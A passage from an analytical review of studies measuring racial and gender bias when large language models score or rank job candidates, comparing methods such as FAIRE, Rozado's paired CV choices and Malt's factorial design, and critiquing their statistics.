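When Bai and colleagues ran the association and decision tests separately, the models sometimes showed bias on one but not the other. The paper reports 15, 17 and 15 biased stereotypes under three sets of instructions. Under those same instructions, the models' average scores for linking typical Black surnames with unpleasant words were −0.03, −0.11 and −0.01, which show no sign of the expected bias. But in one version of the hiring test, the models assigned the lower-status job to the Black candidate 84.5 percent of the time. The pattern reversed for the words "black" and "white". The models strongly linked "black" with negative words, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82, but in the same version of the decision test they gave the negative drawing word to the Black child only 55 percent of the time, which was not reliably different from half. The association test used pleasant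 and unpleasant words while the hiring test used jobs, which may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, a low association score is weak evidence that a model will hire fairly.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

Many newer LLMs write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If comparison makes people reason more carefully, as Bohnet and colleagues suggest, explicit reasoning might reduce stereotyped answers in LLMs too. Apsel and Jones (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* by running the Word Association Test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

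| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude gives the clearest evidence of a benefit, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI figures come from two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop. Gemini had a similar switch, but its score barely changed. Llama had no such setting, so they told it to think step by step, which made no difference.

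Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words that have no social content. For instance, "cause" is neutral in itself but often appears near words like "damage", while "restore" tends to appear near positive words. Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any of the models. They suggest that reasoning may bring answers closer to the social values that developers trained into the models, without changing other associations. They also warn that a reasoning model may have learned to do well on this kind of task but still be biased elsewhere.

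*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, May 2026), a study of medical decisions, used both of Bai and colleagues' tests on ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. All ten showed bias, and reasoning did not significantly reduce it. Stronger associations again predicted discriminatory choices.

The two studies used different models and subjects, and Apsel and Jones's results varied by developer. Neither shows whether reasoning narrows the gap between judging candidates alone and judging them together. Apsel and Jones used only the association test, which always puts two groups in the same prompt.

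### Equal and unequal candidates

The findings on people and LLMs may differ because the studies compared different kinds of candidates. Bohnet and colleagues always paired someone who had scored 10 with someone who had scored 9. Comparison made the difference in performance obvious, and most employers who chose one of the two picked the higher scorer. Many bias probes for LLMs use candidates with the same qualifications, so the choice between them depends on the group cue, as it did with the payroll clerks' identical résumés.

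The mathematical model in Bohnet and colleagues' working paper makes this clearer. It assumes that an employer predicts someone's second score from two things:

*predicted score* = *w* × *first score* + (1 − *w*) × *expected average for that person's gender*

Suppose the weight *w*, which lies between 0 and 1, is 0.6, and an employer wrongly expects men to average 10.5 and women 9.5. The employer must choose between a woman who scored 10 and a man who scored 9. The predictions are 9.8 for the woman and 9.6 for the man, so the woman gets the job. If both had scored 10, the prediction for the man would be 10.2 and he would get the job. The employer is equally prejudiced in both cases. In the full model, employers also revise their beliefs about each gender after seeing the scores, but two equal scores would shrink the expected gap between men and women without removing it.

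Hsee's hypothesis has the same limit. It applies when one option is better on an attribute that is hard to judge and the other is better on one that is easy to judge. Two résumés that differ only in the name involve no such trade-off, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect that comparing them would reduce bias.

This explanation fits Bai and colleagues' experiments less well than it fits tests with identical résumés. Their candidates started as little more than names or labels, and GPT-4 and the other models wrote the profiles. In one example from the supplement, the model recommended Barnes for an executive position because of his leadership skills and Chang for a secretarial one because of her administrative experience, but it had invented both qualifications. The model may have introduced the stereotype when it wrote the profiles, then simply matched each person to the better-fitting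 job. Repeating the test with fixed profiles and swapped names would show whether the bias came from writing the profiles or from choosing between the candidates.

The explanation also covers only comparisons, so it does not explain why people showed strong gender bias when they judged one candidate, while GPT-4 showed almost none when it considered one applicant for a job. The available alternatives may partly explain this difference. The employers in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment always chose between the candidate and a random draw from the pool, and a wrong choice could cost them money. GPT-4 had no other candidate to consider and no reason to reject the applicant.

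A fair test would have the same evaluator judge equal and unequal candidates, both separately and side by side. After the evaluator compares the payroll clerks' identical résumés, researchers could give Lakisha two more years of experience, then give the extra years to Emily instead. If the name only breaks ties, the more experienced clerk should usually win, whichever name she has. If Emily still won against a clearly better résumé, the bias would be more than a tie-breaker.

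## FAIRE, a résumé test that used both methods

In April 2025, Wen and colleagues published FAIRE, a benchmark in which five models scored résumés one at a time and also ranked them in groups. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, which all have newer successors. GPT-4o-mini looked almost free of racial bias when scoring but heavily biased when ranking. The two tests also differed in how race was signalled, which résumés were compared and what the evaluator had to write, and any of these differences could have contributed to the disagreement.

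### The scoring and ranking tasks

Wen and colleagues took real résumés from a public collection and chose ten job categories: human resources, IT, teaching, business development, healthcare, agriculture, sales, cooking, finance and engineering.

For direct scoring, FAIRE used versions of each résumé for five racial groups and two genders. Some versions changed only the name, for example to Eniola Yeboah or Benjamin Brown. Others changed an experience. In the paper's printed example, a candidate who had supported "students in STEM fields" now supported Black, Asian or White students. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of race-related experiences.

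The evaluator received a job description, one résumé and a page of criteria. It gave a score from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions: relevance to the role, significance of the experience, skills, achievements, and cultural fit and personal traits. Wen and colleagues averaged the five scores and subtracted the average for the unaltered original. Most category averages are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with ten résumés and five whole-number scores each, so a typical category average is based on only about 50 scores.

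For the ranking task, Wen and colleagues merged five job descriptions into one and picked résumés that matched one of the five roles. Each set had either five résumés, one per race, or two, one per gender. The evaluator ranked each set from best to worst, and the researchers averaged the ranks for each race or gender over many repetitions.

### Results for race and gender

The table below compares the two sets of racial results. The score gap is the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups.

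| Model | Largest shift from the original | Score gap between groups | Best mean rank | Worst mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.29 (Asian) | 0.30 | 2.6 (Black) | 3.8 (Native American) |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.03 (Hispanic, Native American) | 0.05 | 1.7 (Black) | 4.3 (Native American) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.04 (White) | 0.04 | 2.4 (White) | 3.6 (Native American) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.14 (Native American) | 0.07 | 2.0 (White) | 3.7 (Native American) |
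| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.36 (Asian) | 0.10 | 2.6 (Asian) | 3.4 (Native American) |

GPT-4o-mini gave the Black résumé a mean rank of 1.7 in a batch of five, which implies that it placed that résumé above any given rival about 82 percent of the time. Its scores barely showed this preference, and Native American résumés, which it ranked last, tied for the highest score. Llama gave Asian résumés the lowest scores but the best ranks, and Native American résumés the highest scores but the worst ranks. The two Claude models were more consistent, placing White résumés first under both methods.

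The fixed preference in the earlier worked example could not easily produce both of GPT-4o-mini's results. An 82 percent win rate corresponds to a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations, but Black résumés scored only about 0.01 points above the average of the other four groups. For both results to hold, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 0.01, but the averages for different job categories alone ranged from 4.32 to 4.48. Rounding might still have hidden a preference, because an average of 4.4 on a five-point scale suggests that the model gave mostly 4s and 5s.

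For gender, the paper gives scores only by job category. The next table shows the women's average over the ten categories minus the men's. When only two résumés are ranked, the mean rank converts directly into a win rate.

| Model | Women's score advantage, changed experience | Women's score advantage, changed name | Women's win rate in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 | +0.01 | Inconsistent figures |
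| GPT-4o-mini | +0.18 | Unreliable figures | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.05 | +0.02 | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.09 | +0.06 | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.12 | −0.01 | 62% |

The benchmark's sharpest contrast between scoring and ranking came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored women's résumés slightly higher but put the man's résumé first in 89 percent of rankings.

Two entries are missing because the published numbers cannot be right. GPT-4o's mean ranks, 1.50 for men and 1.15 for women, add up to 2.65. They must add up to 3 in a complete ranking of two résumés, because one gets rank 1 and the other rank 2. In the test of gendered names, all 20 of GPT-4o-mini's category averages are identical to GPT-4o's. The two models scored the original résumés differently, so the same averages appear as a rise for GPT-4o and a fall for GPT-4o-mini.

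The paper's text also disagrees with its table on the racial rankings. The text gives GPT-4o-mini's mean rank for Black résumés as 1.3, while the table gives 1.7. The table is probably right, since its five mean ranks add up to 15, as they should. The text also describes Claude 3.5 Haiku's rankings as nearly uniform, with mean ranks from about 2.9 to 3.1, but in the table they range from 2.4 to 3.6.

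### A different cue and different résumés

The ranking prompt labels the résumés by race and asks for the races in order, so the evaluator's answer is a ranking of races. In the scoring task, the evaluator sees a name or an experience and writes only numbers. A model might treat the groups differently in the ranking task because it sees the résumés together, sees them labeled by race, or has to write the races in order.

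Changing the demographic cue can alter a result even when the method stays the same. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling users' race and gender in several ways. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type, the model appeared to favour Black users with at least one cue and White users with another. One reason is that models often fail to recognise the race that some cues are meant to signal. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 recognised Black users 99.3 percent of the time from an explicit statement, but between 8.6 and 35.6 percent of the time from a name, depending on the list of names.

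In FAIRE, GPT-4o's preference for Asian résumés came almost entirely from the changed experiences, which raised scores by an average of 0.37 points. Asian names raised them by 0.04, the smallest increase for any of the five groups. The apparent preference nearly vanished when the cue was a name, even though the method, model and job categories were the same.

FAIRE's scoring task never used an explicit race label for the candidate. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) combined direct scoring with explicit labels in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. Six small models each rated how well a job suited one candidate, whose profile stated a race. Advertisements with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the ratings of non-White candidates, and a separate experiment identified the explicit label as the main cause. Explicit labels can therefore affect ratings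 without a side-by-side comparison, though this study used different models and a different task from those of Wen and colleagues.

The ranked résumés also differed in ways other than race. Wen and colleagues altered different originals for each group so that the evaluator would not receive five copies of one résumé. That makes the task more realistic, but a Black candidate's résumé might rank first because the original was better. Randomly assigning originals to races over many lists would average out these differences in quality. Wen and colleagues do not report how they assigned the originals, whether they randomized the order of the résumés or how many lists each model ranked. If one race usually came first in the prompt, position bias could also have affected its mean rank.

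All five models ranked Native American résumés last. They may share a bias against that group, but they would also agree if those résumés were based on weaker originals or always appeared in an unfavourable position.

Average ranks vary more by chance when there are fewer lists. If a model ranked five résumés at random, a group's expected rank would be 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The standard deviation of its average rank would be about 0.45 over ten lists and about 0.14 over 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mean rank of 2.4 for White résumés would therefore be unremarkable after ten lists but strong evidence of a preference after 100, if the original résumés were equally good. GPT-4o-mini's 1.7 would be unusual even after ten. Wen and colleagues ran significance tests on the scores but not on the ranks.

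### Scores measured against an unaltered original

In the scoring task, every résumé serves as its own comparison, which removes differences in quality. But Wen and colleagues compared each altered résumé with the original, so their figures combine two effects:

*shift from the original* = *effect of editing* + *effect of the group cue*

Llama 3.3, for example, scored the edited résumés lower than the originals for all five racial groups, including White résumés, which fell by 0.30 points. The average fall was 0.32, and every group was within 0.06 of that average. Wen and colleagues report 0.36 as Llama's largest "bias gap", but most of that fall is common to every group. Editing may have made the résumés read less well, or Llama may have scored any résumé that mentioned race lower, and neither would create a large gap between these groups.

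Even the 0.30 is doubtful. The paper gives Llama's average score for the originals as 4.76, but none of the ten category averages in the racial results is above 4.70, and their mean is 4.55. Measured from 4.55, the reported average for White résumés is only 0.09 lower. The category results also give a very different picture when the two cues are separated:

| Group | Llama's average shift, changed experience | Llama's average shift, changed name |
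|---|---|---|
| Asian | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Black | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| Hispanic | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Native American | +0.01 | −0.25 |
| White | −0.38 | −0.01 |

Seven of Llama's ten sets of scores fell, all in much the same way, whatever the group or cue. They dropped by 0.65 to 0.90 points in sales and engineering and hardly changed in IT. The other three sets stayed close to the original scores in every category. On names alone, Llama appears to prefer White and Hispanic candidates by a wide margin. But to explain all the results, a racial preference would have to lower scores for White experiences but not White names, and for Native American names but not Native American experiences. A fault in preparing or scoring some of the versions seems at least as likely.

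Another test of the same model also casts doubt on a large preference for White names. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B approved White candidates for a phone screen 0.16 percentage points less often than Black candidates, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Their yes-or-no question could have missed a small preference, but it would be less likely to miss one as large as 0.30 points on a five-point scale.

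Claude 3.5 Sonnet's data has a similar problem. In the results for changed experiences, its ten scores for the originals are identical to Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which suggests a copying error. In the results for changed names, Sonnet's originals average 4.34 instead of 4.41. Using 4.34 for both would cut Sonnet's apparent penalty for changed experiences from about 0.1 points to about 0.04. Comparing the racial groups with each other avoids the problem, and their averages differ by less than 0.03 points.

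The significance tests also compare altered résumés with originals, so a significant result means only that scores changed after editing, not that one race scored differently from another.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how misleading such a comparison can be. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was probably sensitivity to any change in the text.

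They recommend comparing each change of group with a neutral rewording that alters a similar share of the text, because larger edits change more answers. On one yes-or-no medical question, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6 percent of its answers when 5 percent of the text was reworded, and 14 percent when 60 percent was reworded. This comparison can still reveal bias. In Yang and colleagues' test on biographies of professors and nurses, making the subject female shifted two Qwen models towards "nurse", and rewording could not explain the shift.

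*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the neutral word "standing" at the same place in otherwise identical text. Across five models, "White" raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.025, and "Black" raised it by 0.102. "Standing" lowered it by 0.008, so the effect of the racial labels was not due to simply adding a word.

FAIRE's changed experiences are harder to match with a neutral edit because they change what the candidate did. An employer might reasonably judge helping White students in particular differently from helping students in general. The names are a simpler cue, though the printed examples also vary in gender. Ryan Wang and Benjamin Brown have typically male first names, while Gianna Ortiz has a typically female one.

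*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms and also found that some penalised candidates for the presence of demographic signals. This is a problem if applicants who mention their background lose out to those who do not, but it differs from favouring one racial group over another. Tests need a neutral edit to distinguish this penalty from one for any added text.

### Separating the format from the cue

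The most convincing sign of bias in the benchmark is that GPT-4o gave higher scores to résumés whose experiences were changed to Asian ones. Its scores for these résumés rose in all ten job categories, by between 0.20 and 0.60 points, while changing the experiences for other groups raised its scores by no more than 0.10 on average. Editing alone cannot explain this difference, because the other groups' résumés were edited too. Better writing in the Asian versions probably doesn't explain it either, because the other four models did not score those versions higher.

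The rankings are weaker evidence about race or gender, but they do show that a model's scores in one task can be a poor guide to its choices in another. Some of the preferences may be real. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* also found that models chose Black candidates more often than White ones, as both GPT models did in FAIRE, and women more often than men. But Wen and colleagues cannot attribute the disagreement between scores and ranks to the method, because they tested only two of the four combinations of method and cue:

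| | Race hinted at by a name | Race stated in a label |
|---|---|---|
| One résumé per prompt | Tested by Wen and colleagues | Not tested |
| Five résumés per prompt | Not tested | Tested by Wen and colleagues |

The missing control is to test both names and labels under both scoring and ranking, using the same résumés and job description. If a racial gap appeared with labels but not names under both methods, the cue would be responsible, and if it appeared in ranking but not scoring with both cues, the format would be. A gap that appeared only when the model ranked labelled résumés would depend on the combination of cue and format.

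The ranking prompt should label the résumés with neutral letters so the evaluator never has to write a list of races. The races should also rotate across résumés and positions. With five résumés and five races, five lists are enough for every race to appear once on each résumé and once in each position. Researchers would repeat the set with many other résumés. They could then convert the separate scores for the same résumés into ranks, which would put both methods on the same scale. Each combination would also need a version with a neutral edit.

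Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, built much of this control into a test of nine open-weight models. They wrote 20 résumés and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a section of additional information. In most versions, this section hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds through community work, activities and interests, and in one version it had no such hints. The models scored versions separately and compared them, in both orders, with a copy without that section.

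When Chen and Xiao forbade ties, résumés with the extra section won between 59 and 65 percent of comparisons, and those whose extra section had no ethnic hints did best. The models seem to have favored longer résumés regardless of the group suggested. When the models had to choose between an Anglo candidate and one from another group, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. The disparity disappeared when Chen and Xiao allowed ties, and seven of the nine models rated at least 94 percent of pairs as ties. When the models scored each résumé separately, the minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

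These results come from models with 8 to 36 billion parameters and may not hold for the larger ones that Wen and colleagues tested. But the résumés and cues stayed the same, so the form of the question was enough to create an apparent bias.

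## Twenty-two models choosing between a man's and a woman's CV

In FAIRE's rankings, each group had different résumés, so résumé quality may have affected the results. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) reports a larger experiment on gender that deals with this problem by showing every pair of CVs twice. Rozado asked 22 models to choose between a CV with a man's name and one with a woman's, and all 22 chose women more often. When the models rated the same CVs one at a time, women scored only slightly higher, a difference Rozado calls negligible. The gap between the two results is smaller than it appears when both are put on a common scale.

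### How swapping the names cancels differences in quality

Thirteen models wrote a total of ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. The CVs contained no names or other signs of gender. For each job description, Rozado drew two CVs from the same profession and put a random man's name on one and a random woman's name on the other. The evaluator read the job description and both CVs, then said which candidate was more qualified. The 22 evaluators included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, all of which now have successors.

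One CV in a pair could be better than the other, so Rozado showed each pair again with the names swapped. Suppose Mary has the stronger CV at first. A model that judges only quality picks Mary, then picks John after the swap, so each gender wins once however large the difference in quality. The swap also balances position, because each gender is listed first once.

The women's win rate can therefore depart from 50 percent only through pairs in which the same gender wins both times:

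*women's win rate* = 50% + (*share of pairs the woman wins twice* − *share the man wins twice*) ÷ 2

Rozado got 30,690 valid choices out of a planned 30,800. The models chose the woman in 56.9 percent of them, so the share of pairs in which they chose the woman both times was about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which they chose the man both times. They chose women more often in all 70 professions, although the difference was not statistically significant for carpenters. The preference tended to be stronger in professions that employ more women in the United States (correlation 0.48). Larger models and reasoning models were no less biased than the others.

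Rozado's significance test overstates the evidence somewhat. It compares the 56.9 percent of choices that went to women with the 43.1 percent that went to men as if they came from two separate sets of decisions, but every choice of a woman is also a rejection of a man. Comparing 56.9 percent with 50 percent lowers the test statistic from 34 to about 24, which is still far beyond chance. The choice of test matters more for single models, which made about 1,400 choices each. A win rate of 51.9 percent was enough to be significant in Rozado's test, but a comparison with 50 percent would require about 52.6 percent.

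The models also could not declare a tie. In Chen and Xiao's test of ethnic cues, an apparently severe disparity disappeared once the models could call two candidates equal, and the preference Rozado found might disappear in the same way. He acknowledges that the CVs were closely matched and that the preference might change if candidates differed more, but he argues that employers often choose among similar finalists.

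### Making gender plainer, or hiding it

Rozado repeated the experiment with different cues. The table shows which candidates the models favoured in each version.

| What the CVs showed | Favoured candidate | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Men's and women's names | The woman | 56.9% |
| Names and a line stating gender | The woman | 58.9% |
| Names, with pronouns after one of them | The one with pronouns | 53.0% |
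| "Candidate A" for the man, "Candidate B" for the woman | Candidate A | 52.3% |
| The same labels, alternating between genders | Neither | About 50% |

Adding "Gender: Male" or "Gender: Female" raised the women's win rate by two points, too much to be chance with this many choices. The line could have contributed to the increase by clarifying ambiguous names, but Rozado lists only five, such as Jordan and Taylor, so most of the increase probably came from making gender more prominent.

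Rozado writes that his design "reveals implicit model biases", which is true in the psychologists' sense. But if the models favored one gender only because names influenced their choices undetected, stating the gender outright should have led to more equal treatment. Instead, it strengthened the preference, so the models behaved as if gender were a reason to choose someone.

When one candidate in each pair had "he/him" or "she/her" after the name, the models favoured that candidate, whether a man or a woman. If pronouns mattered only because they made gender clearer, "he/him" should have hurt men. The models may have associated pronouns with some other quality, or favoured any name with something added. Testing neutral text of the same length after the name would help to separate these explanations.

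The neutral labels show how easily a probe can produce a false result. When Candidate A was always the man, men won 52.3 percent of the choices, although nothing in the prompt indicated gender. Twelve models significantly favoured the label A and two favoured B. When Rozado alternated the labels between men and women, the difference disappeared, as it had to, apart from chance. This confirms that the procedure works, but not that the models are fair when they know a candidate's gender.

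### Place in the prompt mattered more than gender

The models chose the first candidate in the prompt 63.5 percent of the time. Twenty-one of the 22 significantly favoured the first candidate, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second. This position bias was 13.5 points from an even split, about twice as large as the gender bias.

Swapping the order of the CVs keeps position from affecting the gender result, but position can still affect the outcome for an employer who runs each comparison only once. If the effects of gender and position simply add together, a woman listed first would beat a man about 70 percent of the time. A woman listed second would win only about 43 percent of the time, even though the models favour women overall.

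### The same CVs rated one at a time

For the separate ratings, each prompt contained one CV and asked for a score from 1 ("extremely poor candidate") to 10 ("outstanding candidate"), with decimals allowed. Men averaged 8.61 and women 8.65. The difference was statistically significant in a paired *t*-test (*t* = 16.14, *p* < 10⁻⁵⁷) but small, with a standardised gap of 0.09. No single model showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

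Those last two findings are hard to reconcile with the first. The reported 0.09 equals *t* divided by the square root of 30,800, which suggests about 1,400 pairs of ratings per model. If every model had the average gap, each would have a *t* of about 3.4, enough to remain significant after the correction. If the gaps varied, the larger ones should have been significant. Either the tests of single models used far fewer ratings than the overall test, or one of the figures is wrong.

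Rozado calls the effect in the choices "small to medium" and the one in the ratings negligible, but he uses a different measure for each. For the choices he uses Cohen's *h*, which measures the distance between two proportions. His value of 0.28 is the distance between 43.1 and 56.9 percent, which is twice the distance of either from parity. For the ratings he uses a version of Cohen's *d* that appears to divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences rather than of the scores themselves.

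The simple noise model from the earlier worked example allows a fairer comparison. It converts a win rate of 56.9 percent into a standardised gap of about 0.25. For the ratings, Rozado's paired figure of 0.09 first has to be multiplied by √2, because it is based on differences between ratings. That gives a standardised gap of about 0.13. This can also be converted into the win rate that the ratings would predict:

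| | Separate ratings | Choices between two CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference ÷ standard deviation of differences | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Equivalent standardised gap | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Women's win rate | 53.7% (calculated) | 56.9% (observed) |

The preference is therefore about twice as large in the choices as in the ratings. This discrepancy is real, but much smaller than the contrast between "all models favour women" and "negligible" suggests.

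Less noise in the comparisons could explain it. If a woman's name adds the same fixed bonus in both tests, the noise in the comparisons would have to be nearly half as large as in direct scoring. This could happen if seeing two CVs together cancels errors that affect both, as Thurstone suggested it does for human judges.

Rounding could also weaken the result in the ratings. The models could answer 8.7, but the prompt's example was 7.5, and a model that used only whole and half numbers would give many pairs of CVs the same score. Rounding adds noise to the differences, which lowers the standardised gap even when the average difference stays the same. The average rating, above 8.6, also leaves little room at the top of the scale.

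**CV quality** probably has the opposite effect. If Rozado paired ratings of the same CV under two names, differences in quality affected only the choices and should have weakened the preference there, which makes the stronger preference found in the choices even harder to explain. If he instead paired the ratings of the two CVs that appeared together, quality affected both tests in much the same way.

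The two tests also used different criteria. The models chose the candidate better suited to a particular job, but they rated CVs without a job description, for "overall suitability for a professional role". A model that associates certain jobs with women would have more opportunity to use that association in the first task. Rozado could have removed this difference by including the same job description in both prompts. Since he used the same CVs, he could also have counted how often the woman in each pair scored higher, which would give a win rate for the ratings without the noise model.

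### The follow-up on promotions, loans and layoffs

In January 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published a follow-up, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026). Twenty models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose between a man and a woman in 24 kinds of decision. Half of these benefited the chosen person, for example with a promotion or a mortgage, and the other half harmed them, for example with a layoff or an eviction. Rozado again used documents written by models and showed each pair twice, with the genders swapped the second time.

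Women won 56.4 percent of the favourable decisions when both a name and a gender were stated, and 54.1 percent when only a name was. The drop supports the earlier finding that a clearer gender cue strengthens the preference, this time with newer models and tasks beyond hiring. The preference was not significant in the two medical decisions, about organ transplants and urgent treatment.

In the unfavourable decisions, the models chose women 48.7 percent of the time. This result helps to distinguish a preference for helping women from a tendency to answer with a woman's name. The preference alone, if equally strong in both kinds of decision, would have produced a figure of about 43.6 percent, and the tendency alone would have produced 56.4 percent. The actual figure lies between the two, which would fit a mixture of both. But the models may also have handled layoffs and evictions differently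 from favourable decisions, since their preference for the first candidate, whom they chose 57.2 percent of the time in the favourable decisions, largely disappeared as well.

Rozado did not repeat the separate ratings. The report says that models seem to produce fairer results when they assess candidates individually, but it bases this on the 2025 experiment.

### Other tests of the preference for women

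Later evidence casts doubt on the idea that scoring candidates individually removes the bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) describe their results as replicating Rozado's pattern in Japan, but they used direct scoring. They converted 60 American résumés into a standard Japanese format and had five models score each one under 12 men's and 12 women's names. The prompt specified the job and the models gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10.

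Women scored 0.162 points higher than men, about four times the gap in Rozado's ratings. The paired effect size was 0.22, which corresponds to a win rate of 58.7 percent, slightly higher than in Rozado's comparisons. GPT-4o, tested in both studies, had the largest effect in the Japanese test, at 0.38, but showed no significant difference in Rozado's ratings. Hoffstedde and colleagues used different CVs, a named job and a temperature of 0, any of which could have made the preference easier to detect. Direct scoring can therefore show a clearer preference than it did in Rozado's study.

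They also tested two ways of removing the bias. Telling the models to disregard names and gender reduced the gap only to 0.137 points, which was not a statistically significant change. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap. As with Rozado's alternating labels, this was bound to happen, because the man's and woman's prompts became identical. The placeholder was not a complete solution in practice, since GPT-4o refused 42 percent of the requests that used it.

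Other studies in which models judged candidates separately mostly found a preference for women too. In Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test, ten of the twelve models released since 2024 favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap, and GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 points. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which five models favoured female candidates but disadvantaged Black men. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were more likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less.

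A small average can also hide differences between occupations. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) collects experts' reactions to a study published in *PNAS* in November 2026. One of them, Carlos Carrasco Farré, explains that the models penalised women in occupations dominated by men and men in those dominated by women, so the average bias was almost zero. Rozado's gap of 0.04 points is also an average, taken over 70 professions. This problem affects his pairwise comparisons less, because the models favoured women in every profession.

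The strongest contrary evidence also comes from a forced choice. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) asked six small open models whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" should get an interview for 332,044 jobs advertised on an Indian government website. The prompt described the two as equally qualified but included no CVs. Most models favoured men, and the share of choices that went to women ranged from 1.4 percent for Ministral to 87.3 percent for Gemma 2.

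Llama-3.1-8B chose the woman in 41 percent of those cases, although Rozado found that it significantly favoured women. Both tests made the model choose between a man and a woman, so the method alone cannot explain the reversal. Rozado gave the model two CVs, while Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave it only a job advertisement and two titles. With nothing else to distinguish the candidates, the model may have relied more on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. It was more likely to choose the man when an advertisement mentioned coding, hardware or finance, and the woman when it mentioned writing or career counselling.

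## Two smaller studies that found more bias in rankings than in scores

The models Rozado tested preferred women about twice as strongly when choosing between CVs as when rating them. Two smaller studies report a sharper contrast. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann and colleagues at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, found that names barely affected scores but seemed to matter more in rankings. A team at Texas A&M University found that models favoured some groups when they ranked identical résumés, but not when they scored them. Malt's ranking test is only a preliminary analysis in an appendix, and the Texas study is a poster.

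### How Malt measured the weight of a name

Hoffmann and colleagues first presented their study in September 2025. They used a full factorial design, which includes every possible combination of a few chosen values for each attribute. Their profiles of software developers varied in experience, skills, daily rate, reputation on the platform, past employers, education and working arrangements. Each profile had a European male, European female or Arabic male name. They report 10,800 profiles, but the values they list would make 21,600, so one attribute may not have varied freely.

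Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced, read each profile with each of 16 project briefs and rated the probability of hiring from 0 to 10. It did this three times for all 172,800 pairings, and Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the results. They then used regression to split the scores into a sum:

*score* = *score of a reference profile* + *effect of each departure from it* + *error*

The reference candidate is a European man with a master's degree, a strong reputation, and skills, experience and terms that match the brief. In a full factorial design, women and men have the same mixture of qualifications, so the effect of a woman's name is the difference between women's and men's average scores. The sum of the effects explained 90 percent of the variation in scores, so Gemini scored much as if it were adding and subtracting points.

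| Departure from the reference profile | Largest effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| Weaker reputation on the platform | −1.19 |
| Different technical skills | −0.69 |
| Higher or lower daily rate | −0.52 |
| Wants remote work for an on-site project | −0.50 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| Woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arabic name | +0.001 |

Neither name effect was statistically significant among developers. But an average near zero can hide unequal treatment. An otherwise ideal candidate scored 0.026 points lower with an Arabic name, while a lack of experience lowered Arabic-named candidates' scores by 0.071 points less than European men's. Direct scoring did find gender bias in the second occupation Hoffmann and colleagues tested at Malt, writing for search engines, where women's names significantly lowered the average score.

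### What changed when Gemini ranked three profiles

For the appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues drew random groups of three developer profiles and had Gemini rank them for a brief. Skills became by far the most important attribute, while experience and reputation lost much of their influence. Arabic and female names mattered more, as did education, the prestige of past employers and experience in the client's industry.

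Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that models use weak features to break ties. A candidate's name or famous employer may be a poor predictor of success, but the model can use it when it has to separate similar candidates.

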